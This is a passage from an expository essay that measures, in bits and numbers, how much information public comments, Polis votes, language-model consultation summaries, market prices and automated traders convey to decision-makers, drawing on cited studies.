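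Spangher and his colleagues used language models to break the comments into separate claims and match them to the agencies' published replies. About 18 per cent of all comments matched a reply. When they grouped near-identical comments, between 27 and 87 per cent of the groups matched a reply, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent.

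Some comments also seem to have changed the rules. Where an agency modified a provision, 11 per cent of the comments on it contained wording that appeared in the final version. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26 per cent. These percentages can make the comments' influence look larger than it was, because agencies modified only about 8 per cent of proposed provisions. They kept about half unchanged and dropped the rest.

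Shared wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change. To look for a link between comments and revisions, Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided a sample of US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a limit on emissions. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. Uncertainty about whether the EPA revised an obligation therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.89 once we know that it drew heavy comment.

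Even this weak link may reflect differences between rules, because it was smaller and statistically inconclusive among obligations in the same rule. Most revisions were to obligations nobody had commented on. The EPA revised obligations about equally often whether a comment opposed them (62 per cent) or supported them (68 per cent), which suggests that it wasn't simply counting comments for and against. An official looking for evidence may learn more from one comment with a new measurement than from 10,000 that say only "I object".

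### Fabricated comments

In 2017, the FCC asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

About 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. Contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters of repeal. According to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*, some instead copied the names of people who had registered on their websites for other reasons, and another used names and addresses stolen in a data breach. Arbel reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

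Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. According to The Daily Beast's *NY AG Letitia James Says FCC Got 22 Million Comments*, 7.7 million of these came from one 19-year-old college student who used automated software and invented identities, so they carry only one person's opinion.

Suppose an official can't tell which of the 22 million comments are real. If the people named and the fake comments are both evenly split on the question, a comment matches the view of the person whose name is on it about 59 per cent of the time. If that person exists, the comment carries about 0.02 bits about their view, instead of the 1 bit that a comment known to be real would carry.

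Grouping identical texts removes only some of the fake comments. ITPro reports that one company used a text-generation program to produce more than a million comments. Such a program can make each comment different by choosing phrases at random, which adds entropy but no information about what the public wants.

In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area rejected fees on new gas heaters by 7 votes to 5. It had received more than 20,000 emails against the proposal through CiviClick, an AI-powered platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item. Even if each email came from a different resident, the senders would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the district's 17 million residents (the population given in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat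 rules*).

It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, or how many of the emails were unauthorised. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 senders. Five replied, and three said they hadn't sent the emails. With so few replies, the share of unauthorised emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

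### Join and Polis

Taiwan has tried to get more information from each participant. Tang lists petitions, participatory budgets and hackathons among the ways to raise the "bandwidth of democracy" above that of voting. Join, the government's participation website, lets people start petitions and comment on draft policies. The responsible ministry replies to petitions that gather 5,000 signatures.

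Taiwanese consultations have also used Polis, an open-source tool that maps opinions. Participants can write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, which appear one at a time. They can't reply to a statement they dislike, but they can write a different one for others to vote on. The software then groups people who voted alike and shows which statements each group supports.

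Each judgement can carry up to 1.58 bits. If 1,000 people each judge 50 statements, they can send up to 79,000 bits, or 79 bits each, far more than Tang's 3 bits per voter. But averaged over Taiwan's population of about 23 million, that total is about 0.003 bits per resident.

The summary keeps patterns that an ordinary tally would hide. Suppose Polis finds a group of 600 people and another of 400. On a proposal to ban ride-hailing apps, 90 per cent of the larger group agree and 90 per cent of the smaller one disagree. An overall tally would show 58 per cent in favour, which looks like mild support. The map shows that the groups are sharply divided, and knowing someone's group removes about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about their vote. If 90 per cent of both groups want drivers to carry insurance, the map shows that too, and a ministry could start with an insurance requirement.

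The size of the summary depends on the number of statements and groups rather than participants. With 100 statements, two groups and about 4 bits for each group's level of support for a statement, it contains around 800 bits. It leaves out people's reasons and how strongly they feel, and it may merge a small minority into a larger group.

### Summaries written by language models

Most consultations ask for written answers, which take much longer to summarise than votes. The British government has built a tool called Consult to help. According to *Consult*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a language model first labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the topics in batches of answers, merges similar topics, rewrites them in neutral language and assigns each answer to the topics that fit. Officials can edit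 the results.

A 200-word answer contains about 1,000 bits. If there are 30 topics and the answer fits two of them, the two topic labels carry about 9 bits, and recording whether the writer agrees or disagrees adds at most 1. The summary therefore keeps about 1 per cent of the information, although officials can still look up the original. "Freedom of choice" might be the right label for an answer about advertising unhealthy food, but it leaves out any evidence that the writer supplied.

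The AI tool Consult labels consultation responses about as reliably as people do. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Its labels matched those of at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups matched each other 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because its labels could match either group's. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

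Labelling mistakes on individual responses can also cancel out. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for only 60 per cent of responses, yet the ranking of themes was nearly identical before and after their corrections. This is more reassuring for an official who wants to know the most common concerns than for someone whose unusual argument was mislabelled.

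The choice of model affects how much variety survives. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on an American food-assistance rule. All four identified support or opposition correctly about 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But when they named the main argument in each comment, the number of different themes averaged from 137 to 237, depending on the model, and the entropy of the themes ranged from 5.2 to 6.0 bits, equivalent to 36 and 64 equally common themes. A higher figure isn't necessarily better, because a model can split one argument into several themes by giving it different names.

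### Preferences people sent and preferences a model inferred

A language model can also predict what people would write, without anyone asking them. Spangher and colleagues tested this by giving language models 558 sets of proposed rules and comparing the models' criticisms with real comments. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. Asking a model to write as various interest groups raised the share of human claims it reproduced, from 38 to 60 per cent in one case, but mostly because it wrote several times as many claims.

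The errors were systematic. Outright opposition to proposals made up 5 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims, compared with 30 per cent of people's, and its claims rarely included arguments from experience. For most models, predictions that addressed the same point as a real comment matched its position least often when the commenter was a labour union. An agency that replaced comments with these predictions would therefore underestimate opposition, especially from workers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may do better.

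Even an accurate prediction of people's preferences shouldn't count as a message from the public, because any information it contains about them came from what they had already written or done. If a factory worker changes her mind about a safety rule tonight, a prediction based on last year's texts won't reflect the change, but she can report it in a comment tomorrow. An estimate should therefore list inferred preferences separately and count zero new bits from anyone who sent nothing.

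Letters that people send but software writes fall between the two. Suppose a resident chooses "oppose" and "too expensive" from a menu of two positions and eight reasons, and a model turns her choices into a 200-word letter. The letter may contain 1,000 bits of text, but she supplied at most 4 bits.

### How much officials can read

Software makes it cheaper to send comments, but someone still has to take them in. The reading capacity of an office is roughly

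staff hours per year ÷ hours per response × bits in each response

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)* reports that about 25 analysts need three months to analyse 30,000 responses and write the report. At 37 hours a week, that is about 12,000 hours, or 24 minutes per response. The British government says its officials spend 75,000 days a year on manual analysis. At 7.4 hours a day and 24 minutes per response, they could process about 1.4 million responses a year.

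If each response has 200 words, officials take in about 44 bits per second, averaged over the year. Four or five expert typists working without a break could keep them fully occupied. If the analysis keeps 10 bits per response, it passes on only about 0.4 bits per second. If everyone in the country sent one response, officials would need about 50 years to get through them.

These figures are rough. The Civic Tech Field Guide puts the annual cost of consultations at £80 million, four times the government's current figure for staffing, so the true capacity could be several times higher. Responses also vary in length. *Half a million words analysed by AI*, from the Government Actuary's Department, describes a consultation with almost 120 responses totalling nearly half a million words. Reading them once at 238 words a minute would take 35 hours.

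Language models can make the analysis much faster. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), describes a pilot in which a tool cut the time for analysing responses to a local plan from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Reviewers in the Scottish evaluation took a median of 23 seconds to check each response. At that speed, the same staff could check about 87 million responses a year, more than one for every person in the country.

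But a person can read only about 90 words in 23 seconds. The experts who checked Consult's work on the water review spent 22 hours on it, enough for about 3,400 of the 50,000 responses at 23 seconds each. The team also read the submissions from important organisations in full, but most members of the public probably had their answers sorted by a model without an expert checking the result.

The minister who makes the decision can also read only so much. If she spends 20 minutes on a summary, she takes in about 4,800 words, or 24,000 bits, whether 1,000 people responded or 50,000.

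## How few numbers a price system needs

A minister who reads a 24,000-bit summary can't learn much about what each of 50,000 people wants. Hayek thought that a market avoids this problem because the people who know the local facts make the decisions themselves, and prices tell them the little they need to know about everyone else. Suppose a mine floods and copper becomes scarce. The price of copper rises, and a plumber on another continent switches to plastic pipe. The plumber needs only the new price, rather than a report on the mine and thousands of reports on who else needs copper.

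Hayek used this argument against central planning, but he didn't show that prices were the most economical method. Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, points out that Hayek compared them only with sending all the knowledge to a central board. The standard theorems of welfare economics don't settle the question either. They show that, under certain conditions, market prices lead to an *efficient* allocation, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They also show that someone who knew everybody's preferences could calculate prices to support any efficient allocation, but that person could just as well hand out the goods directly. Later economists therefore asked what was the least information any method would need, even if everyone told the truth.

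### One object and two people

In Segal's simplest example, two people could each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Call them Ann and Ben, and suppose the object is a painting. Each knows only their own value, and the painting should go to whoever values it more. If they value it equally, either may have it. They could use any of these methods:

- **Full disclosure.** Both announce their values, which takes 2 bits each, or 4 in total.
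- **One-sided disclosure.** Ann announces her value in 2 bits. Ben compares it with his own and says who gets the painting, which brings the total to 3.
- **An ascending auction.** The price starts at 0 and rises by 1 at a time while Ben and Ann take turns to stay in or drop out. This takes up to 3 bits, but it can end after 1. If all the values are equally likely, the average is 2.1.
- **Bisection.** Ann says "low" if her value is 0 or 1 and "high" if it is 2 or 3. If she says "low", Ben lets her have the painting only if his own value is 0. If she says "high", he keeps it only if his value is 3. This takes 2 bits.

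No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 2 bits. Suppose Ann and Ben exchanged the same messages when both valued the painting at 1 as when both valued it at 2. Each of them acts only on their own value, so they would also exchange those messages if one valued it at 1 and the other at 2. The painting would then go to the same person whichever of them valued it more, so one of the two results would be wrong. The four possible ties therefore need four different exchanges, which takes at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

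Every method that always works also reveals a price, even if nobody mentions one. In the bisection method, if Ann says "high" and Ben lets her have the painting, her value must be at least 2 and his at most 2. At a price of 2, she would be willing to buy the painting and he would be willing not to buy it. The other three exchanges reveal prices of 0, 1 and 3 in the same way.

Segal proves a similar result for a large class of goals, but the result fails for some goals that conflict with people's own preferences or have little to do with them. For example, if the winner had to pay the loser half of what the painting was worth to her, no price could show that she had paid the right amount, because she would accept the same price if she valued the painting more.

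### Counting numbers instead of bits

If the painting could be worth anything up to $1 million, a method that was always exactly right would need infinitely many possible messages. If Ann and Ben could tolerate a mistake of up to $1,000, about 11 bits would be enough. Ann would use 10 of them to give her value to the nearest thousand, and Ben would use 1 to say who gets the painting.

When economists want exact answers, they count numbers instead of bits. A method's *message space* is the set of messages it needs to settle on an allocation. Economists measure its size by how many numbers each message contains, and one number is enough for the painting.

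This measure would be useless if people could pack several numbers into one, a problem that Mount and Reiter (1974) discuss in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*. For example, alternating the digits of two prices, 19 cents and 99 cents, gives the single number 0.1999. But if the receiver rounds this to 0.2000, the prices become 20 cents and 0 cents. Economists usually exclude such tricks with *regularity conditions*, which broadly require that a small change in people's tastes or possessions produce only a small change in the message.

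Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, instead treat two messages as close only if they mean nearly the same thing. With this definition, numbers convert roughly into bits. Each number takes about 10 bits to be accurate to one part in a thousand, and another 3.3 for each further decimal place.

### A thousand people and a hundred goods

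The main theorems concern an economy in which people trade goods that they already own. In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone makes the trade she likes best among those she can afford at the going prices, and all the trades balance. With K people and L goods, a message that describes such an equilibrium contains:

- L − 1 prices, because only relative prices matter and one good can serve as money
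- L − 1 numbers for each person's trade, because what she sells has to pay for what she buys, which fixes the last number
- nothing for the last person, whose trade has to balance everyone else's

The total is

(L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1)

With 1,000 people and 100 goods, a price system uses 99,000 numbers. Of these, 99 are prices and the other 98,901 describe who trades what. A person who knows her own tastes needs only the 99 prices to choose her trade, however many other people there are.

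Leonid Hurwicz, and independently Mount and Reiter, proved that no decentralised method can always reach an efficient allocation with fewer numbers than a price system does. A method is decentralised if each person responds using only what she knows about herself. The result applies to methods that meet the regularity conditions and leave everyone with some of every good.

*The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* (Jordan, 1982) proves, under stricter regularity conditions, that competitive equilibrium is the only method that needs so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than they started. If losses were allowed, other methods could use as few numbers. For example, everyone could double the weight they gave to one good before trading. The result would still be efficient, but some people could lose by taking part.

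The proof that fewer numbers aren't enough resembles the argument about the painting. Suppose that, in an economy where everyone spends a fixed share of her wealth on each good, two different sets of tastes led to the same message. We could replace one person in the first economy with her counterpart from the second, and everyone would still accept the message. The trades must be efficient in this mixed economy too, so the newcomer must be willing to swap goods at the same rates as everyone else. But those rates and the goods she ends up with determine her spending shares, so her tastes must match those of the person she replaced. Every set of tastes therefore needs its own message. Each person has 99 independent spending shares, so 1,000 people have 99,000.

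Jordan compares competitive equilibrium with a rule that maximises a measure of total welfare, again without making anyone worse off.

| Method | Numbers needed | With 1,000 people and 100 goods |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | K(L − 1) | 99,000 |
| Jordan's welfare-maximising rule | KL | 100,000 |
| Full disclosure in Jordan's simple economy | about 2KL | about 200,000 |
| Full disclosure of unrestricted preferences | No finite number | No finite number |

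The welfare-maximising rule needs 1,000 more numbers than competitive equilibrium. It needs 999 of them because the goods a person receives no longer have to equal in value the goods she gives up, and one because the overall level of prices now matters. Under full disclosure, each person reports 200 numbers, which show how much of each good she owns and how strongly she likes it.

Prices reduce communication by only half here because people in Jordan's economy have such simple tastes. If everyone's possessions were already public, disclosing all the spending shares would take 99,000 numbers, and using prices would not reduce that number.

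The saving is much larger when tastes are complicated. Someone's wish for a second coat may depend on how warm her house is, so 100 separate figures can't describe what she wants. Even if each good came in only ten quantities, she would have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to rank. With continuous quantities, full disclosure would take infinitely many numbers, while a competitive equilibrium would still take 99,000. This supports Hayek, but only if people have convex preferences, which roughly means they like a mixture of goods at least as much as an extreme.

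At 10 bits per number, a person's 99 purchases have a capacity of about 990 bits. If she shops once a week, that is about 51,000 bits a year, compared with 0.75 bits a year for a choice among eight candidates every four years. The entropy of her purchases is much lower than their capacity, since most people buy roughly the same things every week.

### When goods belong together

Suppose a farmer would pay $100,000 for two adjoining plots of land but nothing for one alone. A builder would pay $60,000 for either plot and has no use for a second. The farmer should get both, but separate prices for the plots can't achieve this. Each plot would have to cost at least $60,000 to deter the builder, and the farmer wouldn't pay $120,000 for the pair.

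A pair of items can need its own price, and so can any other bundle. Nisan and Segal show that dividing L indivisible items efficiently between two people requires a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles, or 1,048,575 prices for 20 items. Whatever values one person has, the other person's values could make every division equally good. A small change in the first person's value for any one bundle would then make some division better or worse than the rest, so finding an efficient division requires knowing her value for every bundle. This takes as many numbers as disclosing all her preferences.

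Accepting a worse result doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of communication needed. Selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the greatest possible value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half takes at least 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 138 billion bits for 40, which they consider a realistic number of items. They calculate that typing 138 billion bits would take 164 years, counting each keystroke as 8 bits. At an expert typist's 10 bits per second, it would take about 440 years.

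Those limits cover every possible set of preferences, and many real ones are easier to handle. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough, and 20 items need 20 prices instead of more than a million. If we know only that each extra item adds less value than the last, finding the best allocation can still take an enormous amount of communication. But the organisers can guarantee at least half the possible value by giving out the items one at a time, each to whoever gains most from it. For two people and 20 items, this takes only 40 numbers.

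Ordinary prices can also fail under increasing returns, when each extra unit is worth more than the last. A factory in this position will buy as much electricity as possible at a low price and none at a high one. No price per unit will lead it to buy 400 units out of 1,000, even if that is the efficient share.

The economist Calsamiglia showed in 1977 that dividing a continuous supply exactly between a user like this and an ordinary one can require infinitely many numbers. Nisan and Segal found that an approximate answer needs far less information. Suppose there are 1,000 units of electricity, and each of two factories would gain $1 million from having them all. Each factory could report how many units it needs to gain $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $1 million. That takes 100 reports of about 10 bits each, or about 2,000 bits for both factories. The best division according to these reports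 gives a total gain within $20,000 of the maximum.

### Finding the right prices

The theorems count the numbers needed to check an answer, which can be far fewer than people need to find one. They assume that someone who already knows everything announces the right prices and trades, and people then confirm that these suit them. Segal calls this "patently unrealistic". The count is still a lower limit, because any messages that lead people to an efficient allocation must also contain enough information to confirm it.

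People can look for the right prices by trial and error. An auctioneer announces some prices, everyone reports what they would buy and sell, and the auctioneer raises the price of anything in short supply. With 1,000 people and 100 goods, the participants send 99,000 numbers each round. By the third round, they have sent more numbers than full disclosure would take in Jordan's economy, although later reports need fewer bits if people's orders barely change. The search ends quickly if the goods are substitutes, but in general nothing guarantees this. In most real markets, traders and their software move the prices without an auctioneer.

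If a message of b bits can confirm an answer, people can always find an answer by trying all 2^b messages in turn, with each person using 1 bit to accept or reject each message. For a 20-bit message, this could take about a million bits per person. Segal gives an example in which finding an answer does take exponentially more bits than checking one. Quoting prices can be a poor way to search. He describes a problem that people can solve with a number of bits proportional to the number of items, but that takes an exponential number of questions if they can only say what they would buy at given prices.

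Matching workers to firms is easier. A match is stable if no firm and group of workers would all prefer a different arrangement among themselves. With 1,000 workers and 100 firms, just over 100,000 bits are enough to confirm that a match is stable. If firms regard workers as substitutes, a procedure in which one side makes offers and the other accepts or rejects them can find a stable match using at most about 5 million bits. Full disclosure would require each firm to rank 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups of workers.

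Sometimes it is better not to look for prices at all. Suppose two managers have to choose among a trillion plans, and each plan has a 1 in 16 million chance of suiting each manager, independently of the others. About 62,500 plans will suit each manager, but there is only a 0.4 per cent chance that at least one plan will suit both, so letting one manager choose almost always gives the best possible result. That takes 40 bits, while confirming the result with prices would take around 90,000. Segal suggests this may help explain why firms often rely on a manager's authority instead of setting up a market inside the company.

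### The cost of keeping people honest

People may lie if doing so gets them a better price. If Ann announces her value for the painting and then has to pay that amount, she has a reason to understate it. Charging her Ben's value instead would remove that reason, but the 3-bit method never reveals his value.

When the aim is to maximise the total value to everyone, payments can solve this problem. The organisers pay each person the total gains that the others report, so her payoff equals the whole group's gain and she has no reason to misreport. To avoid paying out huge sums, they also charge her a fee equal to what the others could have gained without her. To calculate all the fees, they may have to find the best outcome again with each person left out. Nisan and Segal note that this multiplies the communication by at most N + 1 for N people, which is 3 for two people and 1,001 for a thousand.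 Some methods find the payments with much less communication.

Other aims can require far more communication. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem in which keeping people honest raises the communication exponentially, even with two participants. Bob has a list of yes/no facts, and the right outcome for Alice depends on at most one of them. If the list has 1,000 entries, she can describe her situation in about 12 bits and he can name the outcome in 10. But the payments that would keep Alice honest are as complicated as Bob's whole list, so working them out takes on the order of 1,000 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues designed this problem to be difficult, so it doesn't show that ordinary markets face anything like the same increase.

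### What prices leave out

The theorems assume that each person cares only about the goods she receives. When a steelworks' smoke dirties the washing at a nearby laundry, economists call the damage an *externality*, because it falls on someone outside the sale. The price of steel reflects the cost of ore and labour, but not the damage to the washing unless somebody charges the steelworks for the smoke. Mount and Reiter cite an example by Hurwicz in which an efficient method needs a larger message space because of an externality.

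Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, such as street lighting, but one price can't reflect what it is worth to each resident. An efficient price system therefore needs a separate price for each resident. A town of 10,000 people would need 10,000 prices for a single public good, and residents would have a reason to understate its value to them if they expected to pay according to the value they reported.

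The town may do better without prices. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents independently has a 60 per cent chance of valuing a new library at $100, and otherwise doesn't value it at all. The library costs $500,000, so it is worth building if at least 5,000 people want it. If the council knows these odds, it can build the library without asking anyone and almost certainly be right, because about 6,000 people will want it. By Segal's calculation, finding a set of personal prices that proves the decision right would take about 3,700 bits. But the council would first have to learn the odds, perhaps from a poll.

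Prices can also fail to reveal facts that people could work out by combining what they know. Segal describes a car company whose marketing manager knows which of two designs customers will want, while its manufacturing manager knows which will be cheap to make. The company will make a profit only if the popular design is also the cheap one. Suppose the managers trade a security that pays $1 if there is a profit. If each design is equally likely to be the popular one and equally likely to be the cheap one, neither manager's knowledge changes the odds of a profit, so both may be willing to trade at 50 cents. That price doesn't show whether there will be a profit, although the managers could predict it with certainty by talking to each other.

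Even when prices work perfectly, they reflect people's wants only in proportion to their purchasing power. Suppose a man with $2,000 spends 1 per cent of it on medicine, and a woman with $40 spends half of hers. Each adds $20 to the demand for medicine and has the same effect on its price, though the woman gives up a far larger share of her money. Someone with no money and nothing to sell buys nothing at any price, so that person's purchases have zero entropy and carry no information about what he or she wants.

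An efficient allocation can ignore most people's wants. Segal notes that giving everything to one person requires no communication and is efficient, because nobody else can gain unless that person loses. The theorems about message spaces exclude this case but still allow very unequal allocations.

A government can change the result by redistributing wealth before people trade. In theory, the right redistribution allows a competitive market to reach any efficient allocation. But officials need to know who should receive more, and market prices can't provide that information about people who have nothing to spend.

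## How much of price discovery is done by automated traders

A market price can pass on what people know only if somebody trades, or offers to trade, at a new price. In the 1990s, people still handled most trades in financial markets, but computer programs have since taken over much of the trading. *Price discovery* is the process by which a market price comes to reflect new information. Economists can estimate how much of this process programs carry out, but these estimates don't show how much of the information came from people.

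### Volume, orders and price discovery

A *limit order* is a standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price. A *market order* accepts the best offer available. If the best offer to buy a share is $49.99 and the best offer to sell is $50.01, researchers usually take the midpoint, $50.00, as the price.

People often confuse a group's shares of trading volume, orders and price discovery. Its share of volume counts only completed trades. Its share of orders also includes limit orders that nobody accepts, which a program can place and cancel many times a second. Its share of price discovery is the proportion of lasting price movements that its orders account for.

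Even a share of volume can be ambiguous, because every trade has two sides. *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020) studies EBS, a platform where banks and trading firms exchange currencies. In 2017, more than 95 per cent of its euro-dollar volume had a program on at least one side. But people accepted the offers in about 15 per cent of the volume and made them in about 25 per cent, so programs did about 80 per cent of the trading if each side is counted separately.

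### Measuring a share of price discovery

Some price changes don't reflect any news about what a share is worth. Suppose a pension fund needs cash and sells a large block of shares. The price may fall from $50.00 to $49.90, then recover within a minute. If the company later loses a big contract, the price may fall to $49.00 and stay there. Researchers therefore split the price, p, into two parts:

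p = m + s

Here m is the permanent part, which changes only when new information arrives, and s is the temporary part, which fades. Researchers can't observe either part directly, so they estimate both from how prices move after each order.

The economist Joel Hasbrouck developed the standard method in 1991. A statistical model predicts prices and orders from recent prices and orders, and the method uses only the surprises, meaning the changes the model didn't predict. For each group of traders, it estimates c, the lasting price change that follows a typical surprise in the group's orders. This depends on how far each trade moves the price and how much the group trades. A group's *information share* is its c² divided by the sum of c² for all sources of price changes.

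Suppose a typical surprise in people's orders permanently moves the price by 2 cents, and a typical surprise in programs' orders moves it by 1 cent. Permanent price changes that the orders don't explain are typically another 2 cents. The squares of these moves are 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 9, so people have an information share of 4/9, or 44 per cent, and programs have 1/9, or 11 per cent. Programs could have this share even if they placed 95 per cent of the orders and did half the trading.

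The information share is a fraction of the variance in prices. If price changes follow a bell curve, we can convert this fraction to bits with the formula −½ log₂(1 − share). In this example, people's orders carry 0.42 bits about each lasting price change, and programs' orders carry 0.08 bits.

Hasbrouck later used information shares to compare markets that trade the same asset. This is harder because the prices often move together, and the model can't identify which market led. Suppose two exchanges have equally large price surprises with a correlation of 0.8, and the permanent price change is the average of the two surprises. The first exchange's information share is 90 per cent if the researcher credits the shared movement to it, and 10 per cent if the researcher credits it to the second. Researchers usually report both figures, as an upper and a lower bound. Sampling prices more often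 can narrow the range by showing which market moved first. If this reduced the correlation to 0.2, the bounds would be 40 and 60 per cent.

Chaboud and his co-authors get a single figure for each group by assuming that groups don't react to each other's orders within the same time step. The steps in their records are 100 milliseconds long, or 250 in the earliest years. The assumption is reasonable for people but less so for programs, which can react much faster.

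### What studies of currencies and shares found

Chaboud and colleagues followed euro-dollar trading on EBS for ten years. These are their approximate results:

| Share of euro-dollar trading on EBS | 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in which a person accepted the offer | 65% | 15% |
| Volume in which a person made the offer | 70% | 25% |
| Price discovery from people's market orders | 30% | Near 0% |
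| Price discovery from all market orders | 50% | 20% |
| Price discovery from all limit orders | 25% | 50% |

People's market orders lost almost all their information share. They became less common, and each one moved the price less. Market orders from programs kept a fairly steady share.

In 2017, automated traders' market orders accounted for about 20 per cent of price discovery. Adding all limit orders would raise this to about 70 per cent, but people placed some of those. The records don't show who placed each limit order, so the total share for automated traders is unknown. The model doesn't explain the remaining 30 per cent of price discovery.

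Even in 2008, people's market orders carried only about 0.4 bits per second about lasting changes in the exchange rate, compared with the 10 bits per second that an expert typist produces. Their 30 per cent share was worth about 0.26 bits each time somebody traded or changed the best offers, which happened roughly every 0.6 seconds. Currency traders may have known much more than this, since a single price can record only a small part of what they know.

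The evidence from shares covers *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade very often and hold what they buy only briefly. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013) studied 120 American stocks in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, using records from 2008 and 2009 in which the Nasdaq exchange had labelled 26 such firms. These firms did about 42 per cent of the trading in large stocks and 18 per cent in small ones.

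On balance, the firms bought before lasting price rises and sold before lasting falls. They also tended to trade against temporary pricing errors, helping to correct them. In large stocks, each $10,000 of their unexpected net buying came with a lasting price rise of 0.0021 per cent, or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share. But their trading predicted prices only 3 or 4 seconds ahead. The pattern came from their market orders, while their limit orders tended to be on the losing side of lasting price changes.

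Those limit orders can still contribute to price discovery. A trader who thinks a share is worth more can offer a higher price for it, which moves the midpoint even if nobody sells. *Price Discovery without Trading* (2019), by the same three researchers, found that most price discovery happens through limit orders. A market order moves the price more than a limit order does, but there are far more limit orders, and high-frequency traders place most of them.

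A summary of a seminar at Imperial College London attributes 60 to 80 per cent of price discovery to high-frequency traders. It reports that their limit orders are 50 per cent more frequent than other traders' and have a 50 per cent larger effect on prices. If the orders arrived independently, they would contribute 1.5 × 1.5², or about 3.4, times as much to price variance as other traders' limit orders. That is 77 per cent of the variance from all limit orders, which is consistent with the 60 to 80 per cent estimate.

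### Races between fast traders

Several firms often try to make the same trade at almost the same moment. For example, when the price of a stock index contract jumps in Chicago, some offers to sell related shares in London become too cheap. Fast firms rush to accept those offers while the sellers rush to cancel them. Economists use the term *latency arbitrage* for profiting from public information by reacting to it first.

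Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange records that also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records cover Britain's 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, or 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

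Each of the 100 largest stocks had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often finished 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) ahead of the first loser. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these stocks and about 31 per cent of price impact, which is how far prices move in the direction of a trade after it takes place. The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

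When automated traders race to make the same trade, the resulting price change is credited to the winner's order, but a loser was usually ready to make that trade within 10 microseconds. A person producing 10 bits per second could produce only a ten-thousandth of a bit in that time. The winner makes the price adjust very slightly sooner but adds nothing to the information the price eventually contains.

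Races also make trading more expensive. Anyone who offers to trade risks a loss if a faster firm accepts the offer before they can update it, so they ask for a better price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. An exchange could eliminate the races by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together, so that a firm would gain nothing from being a few microseconds faster. This could also change which firms' orders get credit for price discovery, without changing what anyone knows.

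### Passing on information and adding to it

Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, found that announcements of company profits almost always make the company's share price jump and make jumps in other companies' shares more likely. Accountants may have spent weeks preparing the figures, but if a program reads them and trades first, its order will appear to have supplied the information.

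Brogaard and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading after 209 announcements of economic statistics, such as factory orders and home sales. High-frequency traders used market orders to buy shares after good news and sell them after bad news. They may have been reacting to prices in other markets instead of to the announcements, but either way the information was already public.

Programs can also combine facts that nobody has announced. When offers to buy a share outnumber offers to sell it, the price may be about to rise, and high-frequency traders trade on this imbalance. Brogaard and his co-authors note that some of the information these firms use might not reach prices without them, so not everything programs contribute is a faster reaction to news.

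The labels can also hide information that people supply. Suppose an analyst at a pension fund spends a month studying a manufacturer and decides to buy two million shares. If she chose from 4,000 companies, two directions (buy or sell) and ten order sizes, her instruction carries at most about 16 bits. A bank's program then divides the purchase into 5,000 small orders to avoid driving up the price. The exchange records 5,000 automated orders, although a person chose the company, whether to buy or sell, and the total amount.

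This probably explains part of the change on EBS. During the period Chaboud and colleagues studied, large banks increasingly used programs to carry out big orders from institutional investors, such as pension funds. Traders generally regard these orders as well informed. Much of the information share that moved from people to programs may therefore still have come from people's research.

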